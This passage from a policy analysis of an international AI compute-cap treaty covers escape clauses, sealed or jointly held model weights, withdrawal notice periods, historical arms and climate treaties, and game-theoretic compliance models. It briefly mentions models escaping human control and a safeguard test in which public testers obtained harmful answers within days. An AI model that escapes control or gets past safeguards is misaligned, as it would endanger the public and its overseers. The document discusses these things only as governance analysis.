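**A non-party nears the limit.** C's preparations would leave evidence in chip sales, electricity use and satellite pictures of construction. According to Finke, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, so the parties should usually get some warning. In the example, C would need about 45,000 H100s for a year to train with 7 units. The treaty should require evidence that C can exceed the 5-unit limit, since a non-party that only reaches it has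 a model no larger than those the parties may train.

A could abuse this trigger by helping to create the threat from C. A's companies could sell C chips or rent it a data centre, and A could then ask for a larger run in response. The treaty could deny the clause to any party whose companies or government had supplied C's project. Honest exaggeration is harder to prevent, because intelligence agencies rarely get into trouble for overestimating a rival.

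**Inspectors confirm a violation.** Suppose A suspects that B has secretly trained with 8 units. Good evidence would be unregistered chips, a training record that fails a rerun, or a copy of the forbidden model. A discrepancy in the accounts would not be enough, since a 10 percent metering error could hide 6 units in the annual total. The accused state must not vote on the finding. This requirement is a serious problem for the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, because its Executive Council starts with only two members.

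A state could exploit this trigger by leaking false evidence or by treating a clerical error as proof of a secret programme. Even if B did break the cap, letting A train a model of the same size creates a second dangerous model. The parties should first try to shut down B's model and cut B's permits, and let A train its own only if that fails.

**A party has an urgent defensive need.** If criminals or a hostile state were using AI to attack hospitals and power grids, a government might want a stronger model to find and repair the weaknesses first. It should have to document the attacks, show that existing models can't do this even with permitted post-training, and explain why a new model would be ready in time, since a four-month training run wouldn't help against an attack that will be over in four weeks.

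This trigger is the easiest to abuse. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as much as a defender, and the government may insist that its evidence is secret. A similar exception for national security has caused trouble in trade law. The United States used it to defend steel tariffs that it imposed in 2018 on allies and rivals. When WTO panels rejected the defence in 2022, the US government replied that they had no authority to review its security decisions.

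A small emergency allowance like the one for methyl bromide would be safer. The treaty could let a party use up to 10^24 FLOP to adapt an existing model for defence, provided it reports the use at once and submits to a later review. That is a hundredth of a unit, or a little over two days on 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed in the example. A full-sized run would still need approval in advance.

**Researchers want to run a supervised safety experiment.** Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, so researchers might need a large model to test their safeguards. They could publish a plan that states the research question, explains why a smaller model wouldn't suffice, and describes the secure site and what will happen to the model afterwards. Because this isn't an emergency, the parties can take their time deciding whether to allow the experiment.

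Some supporters of a compute cap have proposed exempting a single multinational laboratory. Critics reply that if a run above the limit is safe, every state will want one, and if it isn't, an international laboratory shouldn't do it either. This objection is persuasive for very large runs, because a model that can escape human control is dangerous whoever built it, but less so for an experiment slightly above a limit with a wide safety margin, since supervision can reduce theft and misuse. The more likely abuse is that a developer passes off an ordinary commercial project as safety research. Sharing the results with all the parties and banning any sale of the model would make that less attractive.

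### Confirming the event and setting the terms

A can't judge its own request, but requiring B's agreement would give B a veto. A panel of technical experts from states without frontier developers could review the evidence and decide within, say, 30 days, and inspectors would approve the run only after the panel agreed. However, Finke warns that governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council and see its power as a loss of sovereignty. Governments would probably accept a panel more readily if it ruled on facts, such as how many chips C has, rather than on whether A needed a larger model.

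The evidence should determine the size of the exception. If C can train with 7 units, A may do one run of up to 7, but it must cover the whole run from its annual permits, so the total budget stays at 60 units. Tying the exception to evidence avoids the vagueness of the 1936 treaty, which let each party decide what its security required.

Using the clause can cost a state less when it has better proof of need. Rosendorff and Milner's clause works without such proof because a state that doesn't need the clause won't pay to use it. WTO safeguards rely more on investigation, which Beshkar and Bond describe as expensive, slow and likely to cause disputes. A compute treaty could charge A little when the panel has seen C's data centre, and much more when A cites a secret threat. Charging A heavily for a danger that C created would also seem unfair.

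Money is a poor form of payment between rival governments, as the price ceiling showed. A could instead give up two permits from next year's allocation for each unit above the per-run limit. A 7-unit run, which is 2 units over, would require it to give up 4 permits. Inspectors could easily check that it had done so. A could also lose the right to use the clause again for three years.

The permission should cover one run rather than a number of years, since several generations of models could appear during a four-year safeguard. It should lapse when the meter reaches 7 units, or after six months if A hasn't started. The 5-unit limit would then return without a vote. If C still posed a threat, A would have to reapply with new evidence. If the threat had become permanent, the parties would do better to renegotiate the limit or use the withdrawal clause than to renew an emergency permission every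 year.

### What remains after the run

When A returns to the 5-unit limit, the earlier balance is not restored, because A still has the 7-unit model and its engineers remember how they built it. By contrast, a tariff stops restricting imports on the day a government removes it, and a navy can scrap a battleship.

This undermines a central assumption of Rosendorff and Milner's model, that a government returning to the agreement is back where it started. In the figures above, B gained $3 billion by exceeding its limit for one ordinary year. If the resulting model kept earning B $3 billion a year, it would be worth 3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = $15 billion. The clause would have to cost more than that to prevent needless use, but no more than $20 billion, or B would break the treaty in a crisis. The range of workable prices would therefore narrow from $3–20 billion to $15–20 billion. If the model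 earned $4 billion a year, it would be worth $20 billion, and no price would work.

*Sealed weights* could restore most of the range. Inspectors would encrypt the finished model when the permission ended, store it at a guarded site and destroy the other copies. B would then get one year's benefit instead of a permanent one. This is the natural rule for a safety experiment, because researchers don't need the model after they finish their tests. Inspectors would have to control the site from the first day, since nobody can prove afterwards that no copy got out. They would also have to control the model's outputs, because B could use them to train a successor. Sealing doesn't suit a party that trained its model to keep up with C, because C will go on using its own.

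*Joint custody* leaves the model usable under shared control. The parties could split the decryption key into three parts, held by A, B and a neutral state, so that any two could unlock the model. If A and B had to agree every time, B could disable A's defences by refusing. With three holders, A can turn to the neutral state if B refuses, although the neutral state might hesitate in a crisis or come under pressure from B. The holders must also keep control of the model after the first unlocking, for example by letting it run only on chips whose licences need regular renewal. Finke describes a more ambitious version, in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them, but does not assume that such a system will be available.

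*Matching rights* are modeled on the naval treaty of 1930. If A trains with 7 units, B may do the same, which makes escape less attractive to a party that mainly wants a lead. In the example, if $2 billion of the $3 billion a year came from being ahead of a rival and matching removed it, the model would be worth $5 billion in total instead of $15 billion. The workable range would then run from $5 billion to $20 billion. Matching also makes it easier for B to accept A's use of the clause.

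But matching addresses only the balance between rivals. If the danger comes from the model itself, a second model increases it, and each party's exception would lead to another. Giving B supervised access to A's model would avoid the second run, though A would have to reveal what the model can do. If the model is defensive, A could share the software repairs it produces and keep the weights secured.

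Whichever remedy the parties choose, they have to agree on it before the run begins, because A will have little reason to give up the model once it has it. The ordinary limits also have to cover what A does with the model next. If A could add 5 units of training to its 7-unit model every year, one temporary exception would give it a permanent advantage, so any further training or distillation should need a new permission.

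## Writing the withdrawal, notice and expiry terms

An escape clause suits a party that needs to exceed the cap for a single training run, but a party whose situation has changed permanently may want to leave the treaty. Drafters have to decide whether a party may withdraw, what reasons it must give, how long it stays bound after giving notice, and whether the treaty itself should expire on a fixed date.

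### If the treaty doesn't mention exit

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, looked for exit clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements. Helfer (2012) reports in *Terminating Treaties* that they found such clauses in 60 percent of the sample but in fewer than half of the security agreements.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the default. Under Article 54, a party may leave at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, it may leave without their consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give 12 months' notice.

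If a compute treaty had no withdrawal clause, lawyers could argue either way about whether a state may leave it. Humphrey Waldock's 1963 draft of the international rules on this question listed disarmament treaties among those that bind states indefinitely and trade agreements among those that a state may leave, and a compute cap resembles both. According to Helfer, Waldock's lists divided the negotiators, who settled on the vaguer wording of Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

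Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outsider that gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators who have read Finke will have foreseen that change, so it would fail the first condition. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to escape a dam treaty with Slovakia, and held that the rule applies only in exceptional cases. A rise in the cost of restraint, like state B's in the first example, would hardly qualify.

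The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, and Helfer calls it an open question whether the convention's exit rules also bind states as customary law. If drafters want a particular answer, they should write it into the compute treaty.

### Five exits

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Most other treaties don't require a reason. Arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough, as Helfer points out, so a government has to explain itself in public but nobody else can overrule it.

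The most common notice periods across all subjects are six and 12 months. All obligations continue during that time, and the departing state remains responsible for any violation it commits before it leaves. The table gives the terms and dates of five well-known cases.

| Treaty and departing state | Notice the treaty requires | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, Japan | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
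| Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea | Three months | 12 March 1993, suspended in June, resumed on 10 January 2003 | Disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, United States | Six months | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Kyoto Protocol, Canada | One year, after three years in force | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| Paris Agreement, United States | One year, after three years in force | 4 November 2019, and again on 27 January 2025 | 4 November 2020, and again on 27 January 2026 |

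Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for every party, as the treaty provided. The other parties had two years to prepare and used them to negotiate the 1936 London treaty, which included an escalator clause. Japan's naval architects, meanwhile, were drawing up plans for what became the *Yamato* by early 1935, long before the limits lapsed.

North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Ten years later it announced that it was resuming that notice and had to wait only one more day. It had already expelled the international inspectors at the end of December 2002, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal.

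The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully, after the required notice period, and without accusing Russia of breaking it. President Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Two days after the treaty ended, workers broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska, on a site that contractors had begun clearing the previous summer. Leaving one agreement can also bring down another, as when Russia responded by abandoning START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads.

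Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to keep its emissions an average of 6 percent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, but they were running about 17 percent above the 1990 level. The government said buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada left the protocol 16 days before the period ended and so avoided the final accounting.

The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal notices for its first three years. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it couldn't do so until November 2020, and it rejoined under his successor 107 days later. The delay kept the country formally in the agreement for most of Trump's presidency, but it didn't secure compliance, because his administration stopped carrying out the American pledge as soon as he made the announcement. The United States could have left sooner by withdrawing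 from the parent climate convention, which by then required only a year's notice, because any state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement. A compute treaty attached to a broader AI convention would need to close that route.

### Finke's proposal

Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, the parties set up a new organisation to propose the conditions under which they would relax the cap. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party may withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

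The model for the new organisation is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties didn't know enough to agree on specific cuts, so they promised to do research and set the cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would postpone agreement only on the conditions for relaxing the cap, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which NATO's members and China have signed, but an outsider that was far behind has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run. The record time for building such a data centre is four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider was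 ready to start.

The result depends heavily on the compute limit. Under the MIRI draft's much lower limit, an outsider could finish a forbidden run within days in an existing data centre, and a member that had to give four months' notice could not withdraw in time to keep up. Finke accepts that construction times could fall if the restricted scale became smaller. Good monitoring of outsiders' chips would warn the parties earlier, so they could accept a longer notice period.

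Four months is short by historical standards. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Most agreements in their sample are bilateral, according to Helfer, and their subjects range from human rights to investment, so the ranking isn't much of a guide by itself. Notice periods also tend to be longer when the parties have strong incentives to cheat, a more useful result that Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) summarise in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. A compute cap creates such incentives, so on this pattern its notice period should be well above the median.

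Long notice may even attract members. Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protect them from others' sudden exits. However, few agreements had such long periods, and the finding may not apply to compute caps, because a state that stops cutting pollution gains no decisive advantage over its neighbours in half a year. The study also found that states prefer withdrawal clauses similar to ones they have signed before. That favours the "extraordinary events" formula, which the United States, Russia and China all know well.

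Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the other two arms treaties in the table. But the Washington treaty allowed exit after a fixed period, and Japan left that way. Omitting the clause would also leave no lawful way out for a party like B in the first example, whose costs rose with no outsider involved. The five-year term makes the omission less risky, since a dissatisfied party might wait for it to expire, but AI can change a lot in five years.

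### Short notice and long notice

A short notice period helps a withdrawing party respond quickly to a non-party, but it protects the remaining parties less than a long one would.

Outsider C starts building a data centre, which takes four months, and then spends another four training a model. Country A gives notice of withdrawal on the day construction starts. It already has enough chips, which it uses for inference, so it can train a comparable model in four months once the notice period ends. Country B has fewer chips, so it starts expanding its data centres that same day. The expansion takes 12 months, and training takes another four. The limit stops applying to both A and B on the day A leaves.

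| Notice period (invented figures) | A finishes after C by | B finishes after A by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 0 months |

The two delays always add up to eight months, so changing the notice period only shifts delay from one country to the other. By agreeing to this term, B would risk falling about seven months behind, which is how far Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, according to an estimate Finke cites.

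Better intelligence can reduce the total. If A learned of C's project eight months before construction started and gave notice at once, a 12-month notice period would leave neither country behind. The parties therefore have a strong reason to track outsiders' chip purchases, even if they share no other intelligence.

The example also assumes that A's exit frees B, which is automatic in a treaty with two parties. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties normally stay bound, so B would have to give its own notice and might be free only months after A. Drafters could copy the Washington treaty and let one exit end the agreement for everyone, but then any member, however small, could end it. A better rule would let the other parties give notice that takes effect on the same day as A's. Each could then decide whether A's departure mattered enough to leave too.

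### Conditions on leaving

**Continued inspection.** A departing party remains legally bound during the notice period, but it may stop admitting inspectors. North Korea expelled inspectors before it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A compute treaty could free the other parties from the limit immediately if a party expels inspectors after giving notice, or shortly before. The departing party would then lose its head start if it shut inspectors out.

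Inspectors could catch an early start at a registered site, because a 5-unit run that takes four months occupies about 96,000 H100s. After the exit they would have no right to stay, which would make their work harder. But treaty duties can outlast membership. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaties end. A compute treaty could likewise keep inspectors at the sites where the parties had sealed models, and could require a departing state to return chips it had received as a reward for joining. The United States and South Korea proposed something similar in 2008 for nuclear material that states acquire as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

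The silos in Alaska and the plans for the *Yamato* show how much a state can prepare while a treaty still binds it. A treaty could forbid a departing party to import chips, expand its data centres or plan an oversized run. Inspectors can check imports against a chip registry and look for expansion in satellite images, but they can't check planning, because a plan for a 20-unit run fits on a laptop and much of the necessary research looks like ordinary work on smaller models.

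A freeze on new chips would still be useful. If A doubled its chips during a four-month notice period, it could finish training in two months instead of four, and B would end up 10 months behind instead of eight. The freeze should apply only to the party that is leaving, because freezing B's chips too would prevent B from using the notice period to catch up.

**The notice period could vary with the cause.** A party could leave for any reason with 12 months' notice. If an independent panel confirmed that an outsider was preparing a run above the limit, the period would fall to four months, less any time the panel had taken to decide. If inspectors confirmed a serious violation by another party, the others could suspend their own obligations at once. This last rule would mostly formalise what states do anyway. In 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range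 Nuclear Forces Treaty, over a missile that it said Russia had already deployed, and suspended its obligations immediately.

Under this rule A would have an incentive to describe a commercial motive as a security threat, so the panel has to decide which period applies. A might ignore the panel and leave after four months anyway. But an exit that doesn't follow the treaty's terms has no legal effect, so A would still be a party and in breach, and the others would have stronger grounds to retaliate. This may not deter a government that expects a decisive advantage within the year.

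**Cancelled notices.** Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its notice before it takes effect, which helps if a threat disappears or a new government takes office. It also lets a state use notice as a bargaining threat that it can easily withdraw. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) describes how the United States gave notice to the International Labour Organization in the 1970s to press it to change its policies, and implies that such threats can sometimes be constructive. In a compute treaty, however, B would have to start building data centres every time A gave notice. At a minimum, the drafters should specify that any later notice restarts the full notice period, which would rule out North Korea's argument.

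A permit market would give a party even more reason to leave before its accounts are settled, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. Suppose that A holds 36 permits, trains with 60 units and leaves two weeks before the annual accounts are due. At $300 million a permit, it avoids paying $7.2 billion for the 24 permits it lacks. If the accounts were due on the day of exit, A would owe the money before it left, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention leaving wouldn't cancel the debt. The other parties might still be unable to collect it, so it would be safer to check the accounts every month and stop any training run that permits didn't cover.

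### Exit terms in the two draft treaties

Both full draft treaties use the "extraordinary events" formula, but they treat a departing state very differently.

| | MIRI draft | Miotti draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | No end date | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Special duties during notice | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None | None specified |
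| After exit | Others may still act against dangerous projects, if necessary by force | No special rules | No special rules |
| Reviews | Every three years | At least once a year | New body proposes conditions within five years |

Under Miotti's proposal, a state can withdraw by giving the UN Secretary-General six months' notice and explaining its reasons, with no other obstacle to leaving. It could spend those six months buying chips and start a huge training run on the day it left.

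At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to certify during the 12 months that the departing state will be unable to train or run dangerous systems. The state must hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If it later works towards superintelligence, the other parties may sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find in older treaties.

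A small state with a few data centres might accept such terms. The United States or China would have to give up nearly all its AI hardware to leave, and no coalition could easily force either country to surrender it. Either would probably stop complying instead. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which kept its weapons despite sanctions.

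They suggest several ways to strengthen the barrier. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. All new chips could need licences that several parties must keep renewing. Or the parties could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. All of these would work without a departing state's cooperation, but each country would have to trust its rival not to switch off its AI services during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

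The disagreement over notice is partly about how to deal with an outsider. Finke wants the members to stay ahead of C, which requires them to be free to train. Scher and colleagues want to stop C with sanctions, sabotage or force, and think another dangerous model in A would only add to the danger. If their plan works, the members have little need for a quick exit, but if it fails, they must still wait out the 12-month notice period before leaving.

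### Ending on a fixed date

A fixed term makes a treaty easier to join, because a government knows that its commitment will end. A fixed term is also trivial to verify. But developers who expect the treaty to lapse will prepare for the period afterward, and Finke warns that the end date would give everyone who opposes the cap a natural moment to lobby against renewal.

Suppose the 5-unit limit expires on 31 December of the fifth year. During that year, A buys 384,000 H100s and uses them for inference, which the treaty allows. On 1 January it moves them all to a single training run, and by the end of April it has a model trained with 20 units, four times the old limit. If B expects this, it does the same. The treaty would then have postponed the race and given both sides time to collect the hardware for it.

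A cap on chips that lasts a year or two longer than the limit on training would prevent some of this. The parties could also raise the limit in steps, as Finke imagines for relaxation generally. If the limit doubled every six months, A could train with 10 units in the first half of the year and 20 in the second, and inspectors could test the 10-unit models before anyone trained a larger one. Effective training would still grow faster than the limit if algorithms also improved. If they improved threefold a year, four times the compute would allow 12 times the effective training after a year.

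The nuclear treaties show that renewal is hard to arrange when relations are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, had a ten-year term and could be extended once, for five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in early 2021, days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad, 2016) examines how a treaty's length affects which countries join it. In the model, countries pollute and invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next agreement. Countries foresee this and invest too little when an agreement is about to expire. A longer agreement reduces this underinvestment.

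The same problem can make countries more willing to join. If only a few sign, they prefer a short agreement despite the underinvestment it causes, because they hope to bring in the others next time. If many sign, they commit for a long time. A country that stays out may therefore turn a long, effective agreement into a short, weak one, and that loss can outweigh what it saves by not taking part. Battaglini and Harstad find that large coalitions are possible for this reason. They also find that if a treaty could specify investments directly, underinvestment would disappear, but most countries would stay out.

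In a compute treaty, the comparable investments are those that lower the cost of restraint, such as new uses for inference chips. In the running example, the negotiators asked B to give up 30 units instead of 20 because its costs had fallen. If B expected another negotiation in two years, it might prefer not to lower its costs any further. The result suggests tying the treaty's length to its membership, for example two years if one of the main AI powers stays out and ten if they all join. But the model treats a non-member as a free rider on cleaner air. It doesn't cover one that uses the time to overtake the members militarily, which a short agreement might reward.

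### Conditions for relaxing the cap

The parties could relax the cap once AI development has become safe enough, instead of on a fixed date. Finke judges possible conditions for doing so mainly by how accurately they measure the danger, then by how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily others can verify them, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. The table gives some of his ratings.

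| Condition for relaxing or ending the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A state that wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents, and a period without incidents under the cap is weak evidence about larger models. A condition based on safety research is more accurate but harder to write. Finke describes a test of safeguards in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened a version of the test to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed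 the cap too soon.

Someone also has to decide whether a condition has been met. Miotti would let the treaty's agency lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. But the agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work. Finke leaves the decision to the parties because some will want stricter conditions than others, and suggests that agreement among a chosen group of them could be enough.

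If the parties disagree, the default matters more than the conditions. Finke's proposal ends the treaty unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a party that wants to escape the cap only has to refuse both. Under the MIRI draft the treaty continues, and a party that wants to keep the cap can block any change through the Executive Council. A compromise would be to keep the cap during a deadlock but shorten the notice period after the first five years, say from 12 months to six. A dissatisfied party could then leave more quickly, but it would have to leave openly and under inspection, and it couldn't end the treaty for everyone by refusing to vote.

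## Testing whether states would join and comply

No court or police force can make a sovereign state sign a compute treaty or comply with it, so the treaty holds only if each state prefers joining to staying out and, once in, prefers complying to cheating. Flexible terms affect both choices. Economists have modelled such choices for pollution since the 1990s and for AI more recently.

### What makes a treaty self-enforcing

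Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calls an agreement self-enforcing if no country can gain by staying out and no member can gain by breaking its promises. The other members must threaten to punish violations, and they must still want to carry out the threat after a violation occurs. If they would do better to overlook it, a state considering cheating will expect them to.

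In the simplest version of Barrett's model, each country that holds back pays a cost c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit d, which is smaller than c. If all N countries hold back, each gains Nd − c. If one leaves, the others can punish it by giving up too, but they will want to do so only if carrying on without it would gain them nothing:

(N − 1) × d ≤ c.

Suppose c is 5 and d is 2. Three countries can sustain a treaty, in which each gains 1. If one left, the other two would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the deserter would lose its gain. Four countries would each gain 3, but they can't sustain a treaty. If one left, the other three would continue because they would still gain 1 each, and the deserter would gain 6 instead of 3.

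Two countries always pass this test, because neither would hold back alone, which is encouraging for a treaty between the United States and China. Treaties with many members pass only when they achieve little, because the test limits each member's gain to d, the benefit from one country's restraint. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about large agreements.

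Barrett's 1998 paper also concludes that if a treaty deters countries from leaving, it needs no further measures to deter cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But this assumes that the other members notice the cheating. A country that trains a model in secret keeps the benefits of membership until someone finds out, so a compute treaty has to deal with cheating separately.

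Ten years later, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) added that a treaty must secure participation and compliance while also requiring substantial cuts. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied perfectly, because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. The credit kept both countries in Kyoto but weakened its limits. Negotiators of a compute treaty could make the same mistake if they granted another exception to win each signature.

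Barrett cites the World Trade Organization as an example of a treaty that works. The United States withdrew its steel tariffs in 2003 only after the European Union had prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 election. The threat was credible because the rules allowed the European Union to carry it out and gave it a reason to do so.

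Permit trading can help a treaty by lowering costs, but it has no such enforcement built in, so the treaty still needs a way to deter cheating. Stavins and Barrett, in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, found that the climate policies that cut emissions most cheaply were unlikely to attract much participation and compliance.

The cost of enforcement also affects membership. A working paper co-written by the economist David McEvoy found that costly enforcement makes environmental agreements worthwhile in fewer cases, but that those that do form have more members. Barrett's formula suggests this is because a higher cost c means more countries have to take part before anyone gains, so each knows the treaty may collapse if it leaves.

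### Gan's game between two rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each government can pause as promised or attempt a *breakout*, in which it secretly advances its AI. This pause is stricter than a compute cap, but the same reasoning applies to secret training above a cap.

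| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both receive C | Leader receives S, follower receives T |
| Leader advances | Leader receives T, follower receives S | Both receive R |

C is the payoff from cooperation, T from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer, R from an open race, and S from waiting while the rival advances. Gan assumes that T > C > R > S.

The example puts numbers on these payoffs. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control, meaning a dominant position over its rival, at 4. In a race or under the agreement, each expects half of that control. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both do. Therefore

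C = 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Gan made up these inputs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Without inspections, the two countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by advancing whatever the other does: it receives 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other also advances. Both therefore advance and receive 1.0, although each would have received 2.5 if both had held back.

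### When inspections can support an agreement

Before the pause, the leader proposes how intensively to inspect, and the follower accepts or refuses. The intensity m is the monthly rate at which inspectors would detect a secret advance. Inspection costs each country η × m, where η is 27 in the example.

The *response window*, w, is the time a country has to answer a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Inspectors detect a breakout within that time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country resumes development and both receive R; otherwise, the cheat receives T.

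For compliance to pay, cooperation must be worth at least as much as this gamble:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T.

Subtracting R from both sides gives C − R ≥ e^(−mw) × (T − R). Taking logarithms then gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

Each country must also prefer the agreement to a race after paying for the inspectors. That requires C − ηm ≥ R, which sets the most monitoring either will accept:

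m ≤ (C − R)/η.

An agreement is possible only if the first amount doesn't exceed the second:

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/η.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383 and the right-hand side is 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

With a 12-month window, inspections need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time to deter a calculating government, because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement would therefore be inadequate for a government that also wants to be safe from an irrational or desperate rival.

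The threat to resume development also has to be credible. In the example it is, because a country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But the condition shows only that cooperation is possible. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will cheat even after signing.

In Gan's model, a state that cheats suffers no penalty beyond the renewed race. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply, especially if they still gain from trading with each other. If a state that cheated successfully lost 0.2 in reputation, T would fall to 3.0 and the necessary window would fall to 5.2 months.

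### Why time runs out

The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, it makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's advances, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster.

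| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the countries stop supporting the agreement after that. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would get 0.70 from the agreement after the cost of monitoring, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

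In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because compute grows. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep the window from shrinking, at least until better chips or research methods had the same effect as more chips. This is a strong argument for capping both training and chips.

The date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries support the agreement |
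|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower makes 41 percent of its progress by learning from the leader | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and doesn't rely on its advances | never |
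| Both are equal, and a breakout needs a 12-month lead to be decisive | 12.4 |

Agreements between similar rivals are harder to sustain because a follower with strong research of its own doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. With equal compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most between such rivals. Halving its cost reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

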